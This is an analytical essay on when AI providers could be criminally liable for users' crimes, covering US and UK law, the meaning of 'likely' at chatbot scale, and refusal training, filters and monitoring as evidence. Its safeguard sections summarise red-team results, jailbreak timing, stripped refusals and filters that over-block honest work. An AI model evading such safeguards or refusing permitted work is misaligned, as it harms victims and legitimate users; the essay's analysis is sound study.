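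Shooting victims still face two obstacles. The first is duty, because American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976 for a therapist whose patient had said he would kill a particular woman, but a Florida appeals court declined to follow it in 1991. OpenAI argues in the victim's suit that it had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. The second obstacle is causation, because a gunman who could have found the same facts with a search engine might have done the same thing without a chatbot.

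Damages may also be too weak a deterrent. A rich company can treat them as a cost of business, while a small developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Criminal law would only partly solve this, since a court cannot imprison a company and usually fines it instead. Criminal law would differ most from damages in its effect on individual managers, because the threat of prison may influence them more than a payment by their employer's insurer.

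Civil law can also be more drastic than its critics suggest. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and failing to deal with risks to minors. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that the suit is separate from the criminal investigation. In September a federal judge returned it to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later that month Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Such an injunction would affect OpenAI far more than most criminal fines, and Florida would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted a crime to be committed.

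Knowledge can matter in a civil case too. California's complaint of November 2026 alleges it, but it concerns OpenAI's own agents, not a crime by a user. A company's responsibility for what its agents do on its behalf is a more direct question than its responsibility for a stranger who uses its product, so the complaint is a poor guide to how courts would treat the Florida shooting.

### Bills that raise or lower the threshold

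American legislators are considering bills that require different mental states. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would create two offences for chatbot providers. As introduced, the first covers anyone who designs or offers a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. The second applies the same mental states to chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. Each offence carries a fine of up to $100,000, and prosecutors would not need to prove that a user committed a crime.

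Every developer of a popular chatbot knows it carries some risk of this kind. Even very careful companies could therefore be convicted under the word "knowing" in the first offence, unless courts decide that a small remaining risk does not count. The condition for the second offence is narrower, because the chatbot must actually encourage the violence. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT only supplied facts, its answers to Ikner would probably not meet that condition.

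Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported in April 2026, would reportedly protect developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms" if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Critical harms are disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. A negligent developer that had published its reports would therefore be protected after a catastrophe but could still face a negligence claim over a shooting that killed two people.

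The White House went further in the legislative recommendations it sent to Congress in March 2026. It proposed barring states from penalising AI developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. The proposal has no legal force of its own.

| Law or proposal | Effect on the provider | Mental state |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's law on principals | Same punishment as the user | Conscious intent that the crime happen |
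| Florida's September 2026 proposal | Fines, payments to victims, monitoring, suspension | Not specified |
| Sheppard's suggestion | Criminal liability, with the defendant left open | A "functional equivalent", judged from the conversation |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Fines | Knowledge or reckless disregard |
| Illinois SB 3444, as reported | Protection from liability for the largest disasters | Lost if the developer acted intentionally or recklessly |
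| White House recommendation | Protection from state penalties for others' crimes | None; the protection does not depend on fault |

The White House also recommended that states keep their power to enforce general laws against AI developers, such as those on fraud and child protection. Florida's law on principals is general, since it applies to getaway drivers as well as software companies. But using it against OpenAI would penalise a developer for a third party's crime, which the other recommendation would forbid. Congress would have to decide which recommendation takes precedence. Uthmeier's proposed offence would be more vulnerable to a federal ban than the existing law because it is written specifically for AI companies.

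## What "likely" means for a tool with a billion users

A popular chatbot will certainly help some criminals, though any given user is almost certainly not one. Britain's hacking-tool offence, *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence*, covers supplying an article in the belief that it is "likely to be used" for crime. This test does not settle which of these facts matters, because Parliament did not specify by whom, how often or over what period the article must be likely to be used.

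### Four readings

Such a phrase has at least four possible meanings:

- On the more-likely-than-not reading, the person who receives this copy, or opens this session, will probably use it for crime.
- On the real-possibility reading, there is a serious chance that this person will do so, even if it is well below half.
- On the majority reading, most people who use the tool use it for crime.
- On the at-least-one reading, somebody somewhere will use it for crime.

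In 2006 the Home Office adopted the more-likely-than-not reading. Lord Bassam's "strong possibility" is closer to the real-possibility reading, though a strong possibility is presumably more than a real one. Lord Lawson's objection, which Open Rights Group quoted, depended on the at-least-one reading. A software engineer who commented on Light Blue Touchpaper applied that reading to himself, saying that if he distributed nmap, a program that maps the computers on a network, he would be "100% certain" that criminals would use it.

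The majority reading comes from American drug paraphernalia law, under which a seller must know that customers in general are likely to use the goods with drugs. In a later ruling, published by Justia, a federal appeals court upheld the judgment in a case about a shop that sold bongs, metal pipes and cocaine snorters, and held that the government had to prove only this knowledge about the seller's state of mind.

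Nothing settles which reading applies to section 3A. Its wording slightly favours the at-least-one reading, because the supplier need only expect the article to be used for "an offence". The Explanatory Notes point the other way, because they apply the test to the supplier's belief about particular copies. Their approach works for a shop selling boxed software, and perhaps for downloads of an open-weight model. It works badly for a hosted chatbot, which is a single system that everyone shares, unless each answer counts as a separate article. The Crown Prosecution Service guidance mixes the readings, since it tells prosecutors to consider both who received the tool and how people generally use it.

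### How judges have read the word elsewhere

British courts have interpreted "likely" in other laws, with varying results. In *SCA Packaging v Boyle*, a disability discrimination case, the House of Lords decided that it means "could well happen" rather than "more probable than not", according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2009). Five years earlier, the same court held that a person asking a judge to stop a publication before trial must usually show that he will probably win, but that a lower likelihood can be enough if publication would do especially grave harm.

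Unlike those two cases, *Wallis v Bristol Water Plc* (2009) was about guilt. Lord Justice Dyson and Mr Justice Tugendhat upheld a farmer's criminal conviction for having unsafe plumbing. His hose taps had nothing to stop dirty water from flowing back into the public supply, and the regulations prohibited fittings that were likely to contaminate it. The farmer thought the chance of contamination was low. He complained that the magistrates had also considered how serious contamination would be, which has no effect on whether it happens.

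The farmer was right about the probability, but the judges held that "likely" in these regulations means a real possibility, one "that cannot sensibly be ignored" given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. Mondaq's *Pollution Risk?* (2010) explains that they thought Parliament could hardly have meant to allow a fitting merely because it would probably not poison anyone.

This ruling would help a prosecutor against an AI provider, because it shows that "likely" can mean much less than 50 per cent even in a criminal case. But the judges accepted that the word means "probable" in some contexts, and Mondaq warns against carrying a meaning from one law to another. The water regulations also concern the state of the taps, whereas section 3A(2) concerns what a supplier believes. If "likely" in section 3A meant only a real possibility, as it does in the water regulations, there would be little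 difference between believing that misuse is likely and merely suspecting it, and suspicion is not enough for guilt.

### Working the numbers

Suppose a man sells a password-stealing program to 200 people on a criminal forum, and 60 per cent of them will use it to steal passwords. There are then 120 criminal buyers, any particular buyer is more likely than not to be a criminal, most of the use is criminal, and at least one crime is certain. The program is "likely" to be used for crime on all four readings.

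OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. If one in a million of them used its chatbot for a crime in a given week, a rate invented here to show how the readings work, there would be about 1,200 misusers that week. If each user's chance is independent of the others', the probability that nobody misuses the chatbot that week is about one in a number with more than 500 digits. Yet the chance that any given user does so is still one in a million.

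| Reading | Forum seller: 200 buyers, 120 criminals | Chatbot: 1.2 billion weekly users, about 1,200 criminals |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Likely: 60 per cent for each buyer | Not likely: 0.0001 per cent for each user |
| Real possibility | Likely | Not likely, unless the feared harm is extremely grave |
| Majority | Likely: 60 per cent of buyers | Not likely: 0.0001 per cent of users |
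| At least one | Certain | Practically certain |

On the at-least-one reading, managers of every large provider would believe criminal use was likely once they did this calculation. On the more-likely-than-not and majority readings, none of them would, even those at a company that took no precautions.

A more accurate rate would hardly change this. Under the at-least-one reading, a provider with 1.2 billion users meets the likelihood test unless fewer than about one user in 1.7 billion is a criminal. Under the majority reading, it meets the test only if more than half of them, or 600 million, are. Every plausible rate lies between those two thresholds.

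The at-least-one reading also depends heavily on how many users a service has and how long it operates. At the same assumed rate, a service with about 700,000 weekly users has an even chance of at least one misuser in a week, and one with about 13,000 has the same chance over a year. A small developer would therefore become guilty by attracting more customers or staying in business, without changing its product.

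### How much of the use is criminal?

Providers publish more about cases of misuse than about how common it is. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Such reports prove that misuse happens, but they include only what the company detected and chose to publish. A count of users is also a poor guide to harm, because the single user in the extortion case had at least 17 victims.

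OpenAI's report gave one comparative estimate, that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than criminals use it to carry them out. By that estimate, scammers had at least a quarter of the conversations of those two kinds, but the criminal share of all ChatGPT conversations must be far smaller. Whether a tool is "mostly" lawful therefore depends partly on which conversations one counts.

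Studies of ordinary use don't measure how much of it is criminal. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than a million conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent. The writing category would include both a fraudster's letter to a pensioner and a bank's letter warning her about the fraud.

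Providers can estimate rare behaviour when they look for it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Criminal use may be much rarer or more common, and criminals have more reason to disguise what they are doing. If criminal use were equally common, 1.8 million people a week would be misusing the service, and the results in the table would be the same.

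Police data are unlikely to fill the gap. A fraud victim sees the message but not the program that wrote it, so the officer taking the report usually has nothing to record about AI. Investigators who seize a fraudster's laptop may find evidence of AI use, but only for criminals the police catch. Providers' figures also leave out people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

The same gap exists for older tools. Cobalt Strike imitates an intruder in a computer network, and security firms use it for authorised tests. Criminals have long used pirated copies. In June 2024, police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses connected with criminal use of the program, and service providers had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week. In 2025 Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, said the number of unauthorised copies observed had fallen by 80 per cent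 in two years.

Neither figure gives the criminal share of all use, because investigators look for hostile servers and may never notice a licensed copy used in an authorised test. It is also unclear whether pirated copies should count. Fortra checks its customers, so each sale is probably lawful, but pirated copies very often go to criminals. Counting them might make most use criminal, even though Fortra did not supply them to the criminals.

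### Counting the criminal share

One proposed fix is to adopt the majority reading or something near it, so that a supplier is guilty only if a large share of the tool's use is criminal. This would protect mainstream providers but still cover a person who retrains a model for fraudsters and sells it on their forum. A jury could also understand it fairly easily.

A supplier can reduce the percentage of its users who are criminals without reducing crime. If the forum seller gave his program to 1,000 honest students, criminals would fall from 60 per cent of his users to 10 per cent, but he would still have equipped 120 thieves. The chatbot in the example helps ten times as many criminals every week as he does in total, yet it passes the share test because it has so many honest users.

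The share also depends on what one counts. According to FindLaw's *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), Lana Acty's company ran a diet-aid store and an art gallery as well as the shop that sold the pipes. Nobody would let her lower the share by counting the gallery's visitors along with the pipe buyers. But a chatbot's uses aren't divided into separate shops, so a prosecutor could count only requests for code that steals passwords, while the provider could count all requests for code.

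One reader of Light Blue Touchpaper also asked how anyone could apply a 50 per cent test without seizing the logs of every website that hosted a tool. He added that Britain has very few baseball teams, so thugs might well buy most of its baseball bats, and asked whether the real players should then lose theirs. The baseball example shows that a majority test can be too strict as well as too lenient.

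### Counting only added help

Another way to repair the test is to consider what the tool gives a criminal beyond what he could easily get elsewhere. On this view, a chatbot that repeats a page from a library book has not made a crime meaningfully easier, even if a criminal reads the answer. OpenAI made a version of this argument about the Florida shooting, and Anthropic made one when it disputed the US government's order on Fable.

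The argument is persuasive as policy. Blocking facts that anyone can find with a search engine does little good, and the refusals burden honest users. Researchers can also measure how much help a model adds by giving some volunteers a model and others only a search engine, then comparing how well they do a task.

However, how much a tool helps a criminal is a separate question from how likely the crime is, and section 3A sets no minimum amount of help. English accomplice law does not require the help to have made a difference either. Under *R v Jogee*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant gave assistance, but not that it affected the outcome. For example, a man who hands a burglar a ladder can be guilty even if another ladder was already leaning against the wall.

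The comparison also depends on what counts as freely available. If ten companies offer equally capable models, each can point to the other nine and claim to have added nothing itself, although together they may have added a great deal. An open-weight release makes this problem worse, because every later provider can cite it.

California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models requires large developers to publish safety plans. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A company can therefore argue that a textbook contains the same information, but not that a competitor's chatbot would supply it. The law is regulatory and covers only very large disasters, but a legislature could use the same comparison in a criminal offence of supplying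 tools.

Even so, added help is a better measure of the information a model supplies than of the labour it saves. A model that writes ten thousand personalised messages for a fraudster gives him nothing he could not in principle have written himself, but in practice he would never have had the time.

Counting only the misusers who get added help would not take a large provider outside the at-least-one reading either. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,200 weekly misusers get only what they could have found in a library. The other 200 get real help, so it is still practically certain that at least one misuser does.

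### Weighing the gravity of the harm

The water case suggests a third fix, which is to count a small chance as "likely" if the harm is serious enough. This matches common sense, since a provider may reasonably tolerate a tiny chance that a user will write a rude email but not the same chance that a user will build a biological weapon.

The weighing still has to be done either per user or in total, and the results can be very different. If each of the 1,200 misusers cheats someone out of £500 in a week, the expected loss per user is a twentieth of a penny, which anyone could sensibly ignore. The total is £600,000 a week, or more than £31 million a year.

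Such a test would fit awkwardly in section 3A, which covers crimes of very different gravity. One is simple unauthorised access, such as reading a former partner's email, with a maximum sentence of two years. Another is an attack that endangers human welfare or national security, which can lead to life imprisonment. "Likely" would have to mean a much lower probability for the second crime than for the first, within the same sentence of the Act. A supplier of a general hacking tool, who may foresee both crimes, could not tell which probability applied to him.

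Considering the gravity of the harm worked better in the farmer's case because there was only one kind of harm and the remedy was an ordinary plumbing part. A legislature could create similar conditions by writing a separate offence for each grave harm and stating the precautions it expects, as Britain has partly done for fake nude images.

### Naming the crime or the criminal

The last repair would require the supplier to foresee something more specific than "crime", such as a specific type of crime (stealing passwords, for example) or a specific person.

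Limiting the test to a particular type of crime barely helps a very large provider. If the 1,200 weekly misusers are spread equally among 100 types of crime, each type has an average of twelve. The chance that a given type has none in a particular week is then about six in a million. The provider can therefore name all 100 types and be almost sure that each will occur.

Requiring a specific person changes the result completely, because it no longer depends on totals across all users. This requirement also fits the Explanatory Notes' focus on particular articles, and it prevents the belief limb from making a provider liable just because its tool is popular. For a stranger who has just opened an account, the likelihood of misuse stays near one in a million. It may rise to near certainty if he explains whose computer he plans to break into, though the company's staff may never read his explanation.

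A likelihood test about one identified person is close to a test of specific knowledge, and section 3A(2) should probably reach no further than that for a hosted chatbot. The drawback is that the provider has a duty only where it has reason to suspect someone. If one of the 1,200 misusers announces his plan and the provider bans him, it has no duty under this version of the test regarding the other 1,199.

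## Does refusal training show innocence or foresight?

Refusal training applies to every user's requests, so it can obstruct criminals the provider never identifies. Suppose a fraudster still gets scam messages out of a chatbot, and its provider is prosecuted. The defence could argue that the refusal training proves the company tried to stop people like him. The prosecutor could reply that the company would not have trained the model to refuse requests for scam messages unless it expected people to make them.

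Both lawyers are drawing a fair inference. Which one helps more depends on the mental state that the prosecution has to prove.

### What the training proves

Refusals are good evidence against purpose, since a company that wanted fraudsters as customers would be unlikely to train its model to refuse them. They also make misuse less likely, and they may count towards the "all reasonable steps" that excuse a supplier under Britain's law on fake nude images. Safeguards that exist only for show are an exception. Backpage removed explicit wording from its advertisements, which helped to convict its managers because it made illegal advertisements easier to publish.

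Refusal training does show that a company foresaw misuse, as the prosecutor argues, but it seldom adds much to the case, because a company that released a chatbot in 2026 without it would have foreseen misuse too. Everyone in the industry knows that misuse happens. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that a developer's technical expertise can itself support an inference of intent, since experienced people do not really trust that nobody will misuse a model. They add that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of the largest models to assess and reduce such risks. Prosecutors can therefore usually prove foresight without mentioning refusal training, but the defence has few better ways to show what the managers wanted.

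A provider faces more legal risk when it knows of a gap in its refusal training. If testers report that the model writes convincing scam messages in one language, and the managers release it unchanged, they have foreseen a specific failure and accepted it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that a provider that learns of abuse images in its data and rejects countermeasures because of the cost may be giving prosecutors evidence against itself.

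| What the prosecution must prove | Effect of refusal training | Effect of a known gap left open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helps the provider a good deal | Hurts little, unless the gap was there to attract criminals |
| Specific knowledge of one user's crime | Almost none | Almost none |
| Belief that crime is likely | Shows that the provider thought about misuse, but gives it reason to expect less | Gives it reason to expect more |
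| Conditional intent | Shows that it saw the risk, but suggests that it did not accept it | Suggests acceptance |
| Recklessness | Shows that it saw the risk, but makes the risk easier to justify | Makes the risk harder to justify |
| Objective test with a safeguards defence | Counts as a step taken | May reveal a reasonable step not taken |

A prosecutor relying on conditional intent must show that managers saw the danger and accepted it. In the middle rows, a document showing refusal training proves the first point but makes the second harder to prove.

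### How the safeguards work

Refusal training changes the model itself, so every copy tends to refuse.

A filter is separate software, often a second model, that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and can stop the exchange. It runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can tighten or loosen it without changing the model. Many providers also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

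Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage filter for hacking requests. A small detector reads the model's internal signals during every conversation and flags conversations that seem to concern hacking. A separate model then reviews the flagged conversations, along with the detector's result, and decides whether to block the request. On most of Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead, so the user gets no more help with hacking than that model could already give.

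Filters are evidence of what a provider believes because someone has to decide what they block. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1's users search for flaws in a program's source code, the text that programmers write. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches customers, because attackers are more likely to need it. The company has therefore stated in writing which of the two requests it considers more likely to be criminal. That statement would be very strong evidence for a prosecutor trying to prove what the company believed, but the same page shows that the company acted on its belief by blocking the riskier search.

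### How well they work

Anthropic tests its models on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counts how often the answers do not help with the harm. It also counts how often the models wrongly refuse lawful questions on the same subjects. Most of the areas Anthropic names involve crime, such as illegal drugs and targeted violence, but one is disordered eating.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, consumer app | Lawful requests refused, no system prompt | Lawful requests refused, consumer app |
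|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The tests leave out the filters, so real users face more obstacles than these figures suggest. The failures are also milder than they look. In one, Fable 5.1 declined to give a drug dose and then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's graders counted many such answers as failures even when the model was discouraging drug use. The first column therefore doesn't show that the model "helps with one crime in nineteen," as a prosecutor might tell a jury.

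The low refusal rates for lawful questions also do not count blocks by the filters, which cause most of the trouble for honest users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, the June version, because its safeguards kept passing their work to a weaker model. On the ProgramBench test, this happened every time. Anthropic has since reduced the false alarms, but says that Fable 5.1's hacking filter will still block some harmless work while the company improves it.

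A model that refuses more malicious requests may also refuse more lawful ones. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests in its coding tool much more reliably than the model before it, but also refused more lawful requests. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested without filters, the model helped with lawful and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often. A jury that heard only about the low refusal rate for malicious requests would think the company had grown careless. If it also heard about the security engineers the model now helps, it might find the company's choice defensible.

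Determined attackers can still sometimes get past safeguards, so companies hire experts to try. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by also using a second, weaker model. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan asked the model 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two.

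Those testers worked under contract for the company whose model they tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of government testing of several companies' systems. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that its experts needed more time to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that protection varied substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse.

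This variation matters more in court than the average. If every company's safeguards failed equally often, a defendant could argue that nobody knew how to do better. That argument is harder for a provider whose safeguards fail much more often than its competitors', especially against a kind of misuse that others have learned to block.

### What the numbers do to a likelihood test

The imaginary chatbot has 1,200 criminals among its 1.2 billion weekly users. If each criminal asks for help once and the safeguards stop 99.53 per cent of them, as in Anthropic's consumer app, about six get help instead of 1,200. The chance that any given user gets help with a crime falls from one in a million to about one in 200 million.

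Yet the provider can still be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one criminal will succeed that week, and real criminals try more than once. If "likely" means that somebody will use the tool for crime, these safeguards make no legal difference. They even help the prosecution, because the company has measured its own failure rate and knows how many users it has. The same figures are excellent evidence for the defence if "likely" refers to a particular user.

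Test results can also document a specific weakness. In Anthropic's child-safety tests, a simulated user tried step by step to get Fable 5.1 to behave inappropriately. The model behaved appropriately throughout 84 per cent of the conversations when it had no system prompt, and throughout all of them when it had the consumer app's instructions. Anthropic therefore encourages businesses that build on the bare model to add their own instructions.

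A prosecutor could say that the company knew about the weakness and left its customers to deal with it. The company could answer, more convincingly, that it published the result, that its filters were off during the test, and that the score was within the margin of error of its earlier models' scores.

Much would still depend on what the company did after reading the result. When the UK AI Security Institute tested biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, it found dozens of vulnerabilities and worked with the companies to fix them. A known gap is weak evidence that a company accepted the risk if engineers are fixing it, but strong evidence if managers have shelved the fix.

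### Models sold as "uncensored"

A seller who advertises a model as uncensored shows that he knows what refusals are and that some customers want to avoid them. This is about as strong evidence of foresight as refusal training, but unlike refusal training, it offers no evidence in his favour. In Germany, where a lack of moderation may suggest that a provider accepted the risk, he would start in a weak position.

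A seller who removes refusals may have the innocent explanation that they annoy honest people. The strength of that explanation depends on how often mainstream models wrongly refuse, which varies by subject. A seller who offers an unfiltered coding model to security engineers can point to the testers whose work Fable 5 kept passing to a weaker model. It is harder to see which honest users benefit when a seller removes an image model's refusal to sexualise children. The explanation will become less convincing as mainstream models get better at distinguishing honest requests from criminal ones.

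What the provider did to the model also matters. A researcher may publish a model that has never had refusal training, to study how such training works. Someone who trains the refusals out of a model will have to explain why he wanted the one obvious effect, which is that the model answers requests it used to refuse.

### The same model with fewer safeguards

Anthropic still sells one model in two forms. Fable is for the public, and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, is for vetted customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

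Suppose an approved customer uses Mythos to break into a hospital's network. A prosecutor could easily argue that the company believed the model was too risky for the public without its safeguards, yet supplied it to this customer with fewer of them. The prosecutor could also point to Fable as proof that a safer version was available.

But the checks make criminal use less likely. A provider that has verified a security firm has good reason to expect lawful work, just as a locksmith's supplier who asks for proof of trade has good reason to think the next customer is a locksmith. Britain's prosecutors already distinguish between tools supplied to a closed, vetted list of professionals and tools on open sale. Vetting by the company is also more reliable than leaving the model to judge who is authorised. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims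 of authorisation it could not verify.

How far the programme protects the company depends on how well staff vet applicants. If they approve every application within a minute, the programme is evidence that the company knew it ought to check and did not, which is worse for the company than having no programme. The contents of an application may also matter. If a customer asks for the biology safeguards to be lifted but describes a business selling garden furniture, the company has a reason to suspect that particular customer, which it rarely has with an anonymous member of the public.

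### Open-weight models and the moment of release

Refusal training is weaker evidence of innocence for an open-weight provider than for a hosted one, because the developer's own filters don't come with a published model and the developer knows that users can train the refusals away. The training will stop a casual offender who gives up when refused, but the developer cannot claim to have expected it to stop anyone determined. It is equally strong evidence in both cases that the developer foresaw misuse.

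A jury considering reasonable steps would therefore look for precautions that still work after someone downloads the model. These include leaving dangerous material out of the training data and staging the release so that a limited group tests the model before the public gets it, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend for models that make photorealistic images. For some abilities, the only effective precaution may be to keep the model on the provider's servers.

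There is a strong case for judging the developer only by its state of mind on the day of release. It loses control of the file once it publishes it, and criminal law normally requires the guilty mind to exist at the time of the guilty act. That principle helped to clear the Cyberbunker's operators of aiding their customers.

Many developers, though, keep supplying a model after release. Suppose a developer publishes a model in March and learns in July that a gang has stripped out its refusals and is using it for fraud. The developer cannot do anything about copies already downloaded, and what it learned in July should not make supplying them a crime. But if the model can still be downloaded in August, each new download is arguably a new supply by a developer that now knows more. If the developer releases an improved version in September with the same weakness, what it learned in July clearly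 counts.

The German study goes further. It would judge a file published in March by the safeguards available when someone downloads it in December. It would be fairer to judge the safeguards by what was possible at release, and any later supply by what the developer had learned since. Even then, a court should hesitate to treat an open download page as acceptance, because taking the page down may stop hardly anyone once thousands of copies are in circulation.

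### Who answers for an altered model

The German study shifts liability mainly to whoever last modified the model, the person closest to the crime. That is right in the ordinary case, where someone removes the refusals from a published model and sells it to fraudsters.

Distance is a less reliable guide when the alteration had nothing to do with the crime. Suppose a hobbyist trains a published model on ten thousand recipes to improve its food writing, then puts the result online. A stranger uses it to write scam messages, which the original model would have produced just as easily. The hobbyist was the last to modify the model, but contributed nothing to the fraud beyond making the modified version available. If anyone besides the fraudster is to blame, it is more likely the developer, who released a model that would write scam messages.

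The answer is even harder if the hobbyist weakened the model's refusals by accident. Further training on harmless material can do this, so the recipes may be why the model now helps the fraudster. Unless the hobbyist had noticed the change, he would be innocent under any test that depends on what he actually foresaw. Under a negligence test, the question would be whether someone who republishes a model ought to check that its refusals still work. It seems reasonable to expect that of a company, but less so of a hobbyist.

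The study does not clear the original developer of all responsibility, and a sensible way to judge the developer's share is by how much work the alteration took. A developer whose safeguards an amateur can remove in an afternoon has contributed more to any crime that follows than one who left the dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that the criminal had to supply it.

### Punishing the careful

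If prosecutors could use a company's safeguards to prove its guilt, a cautious lawyer would advise the company not to build them, or at least not to document them. System cards that now report failure rates to two decimal places would become shorter and vaguer. Small developers, who cannot afford to litigate the question, would have the most reason to avoid learning how often their safeguards fail.

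Online services faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1991 a federal court in New York dismissed a defamation claim against CompuServe, which had not reviewed the material it carried. In 1995 a New York state court held that a rival service, Prodigy, was legally the publisher of a user's defamatory message, partly because it screened messages for offensive content. Services that screened content therefore risked more liability than those that did not. Congress reversed that result in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith but does not affect federal criminal law.

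A rule of evidence might serve the same purpose for AI providers. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a precaution taken after an accident cannot be used to prove negligence or culpable conduct. A shop can therefore repair a broken stair without admitting that it should have done so earlier. The rule would protect a provider that tightened its filter after a crime. It would not cover refusal training, which comes before release, so legislators would have to extend it. They could specify that a safeguard is not evidence that the provider believed misuse was likely or accepted it.

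Such a rule should prevent prosecutors from using a precaution as evidence of foresight, but still let the jury see warnings that the provider ignored. Otherwise, managers who skipped a week's work on a filter against child abuse images could hide the report in which an engineer explained what the filter would prevent. A provider that relies on its safeguards in its defence should also have to disclose how they performed, since a jury cannot judge them from the favourable results alone.

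Companies find gaps in their safeguards by testing, so a rule that admits test warnings as evidence still gives a company worried about liability a reason not to test. A safeguards defence weakens that incentive, because a company that never tested will struggle to prove that it took all reasonable steps. The doctrine of wilful blindness also weakens it if the company already suspected what the tests would reveal. Under a pure belief test, such as the one in Britain's hacking-tool offence, only wilful blindness would count against a company that avoided testing, and prosecutors would have to prove the suspicion.

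A judge could do part of this without legislation by directing jurors that refusal training cannot by itself prove that a provider expected or accepted a crime. That would do little harm to the prosecution's case, since foresight of some misuse is seldom in dispute.

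## Does watching users create guilty knowledge?

A provider learns about its model from refusal training and about particular people from usage monitoring. Any company with a billion users knows in general that some of them are criminals, even if it monitors none of them. When one of its reviewers reads a conversation in which a user plans a fraud, the company may gain specific knowledge, which meets the knowledge requirement of far more laws than general awareness does.

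The reviewer can then ban the user, which is one of the main reasons companies monitor. But if she misjudges the conversation, or leaves it in a queue for a month, her employer may be in a worse legal position than a competitor that never looked. A law that punishes only suppliers who know about a crime can therefore reward those who avoid finding out.

### What providers look at

Monitoring usually begins with software. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's minister for artificial intelligence in a letter that an automated system flags an account, and staff then decide whether the user has broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI also tries to recognise banned users who open new accounts. In Anthropic's filter for hacking requests, a second model does the reviewing, so the company can block a request without any employee seeing it.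 Both companies publish reports on some of the criminal operations they have shut down.

Some customers are exempt from much of this monitoring. Providers have let approved businesses, such as those handling medical records, sign agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but a reviewer can't go back and read the conversation a week later.

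### What a flag is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider has a million accounts and one in 10,000 belongs to a criminal. Its classifier, the program that flags suspicious accounts, catches 90 per cent of the criminals and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

The classifier flags 90 of the 100 criminals and about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest users. Only about 8 per cent of flagged accounts (90 out of 1,090) therefore belong to criminals. The classifier wrongly flags only one honest user in a thousand, but most flags are still mistakes because honest users far outnumber criminals.

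The company now runs a second check on the flagged accounts, with the same error rates. It flags 81 of the 90 criminals and one of the 1,000 honest users, so an account flagged twice is about 99 per cent likely to be criminal.

That jump depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. Two classifiers given the same chapter of a crime novel will probably make the same mistake, and if the second always agreed with the first, the chance would stay at 8 per cent. Evidence of another kind, such as payment with a stolen card, adds more than another reading of the same text.

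The probability that a flagged account is criminal also depends on what share of users are criminals, which providers don't know. If the share is one in a million, as in the earlier ChatGPT examples, an account with one flag is less than 0.1 per cent likely to be criminal, and an account with two is about 45 per cent likely. A prosecutor who tells a jury that a provider ignored two flags would have to explain how likely the account was to be criminal given those flags.

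### When each test is met

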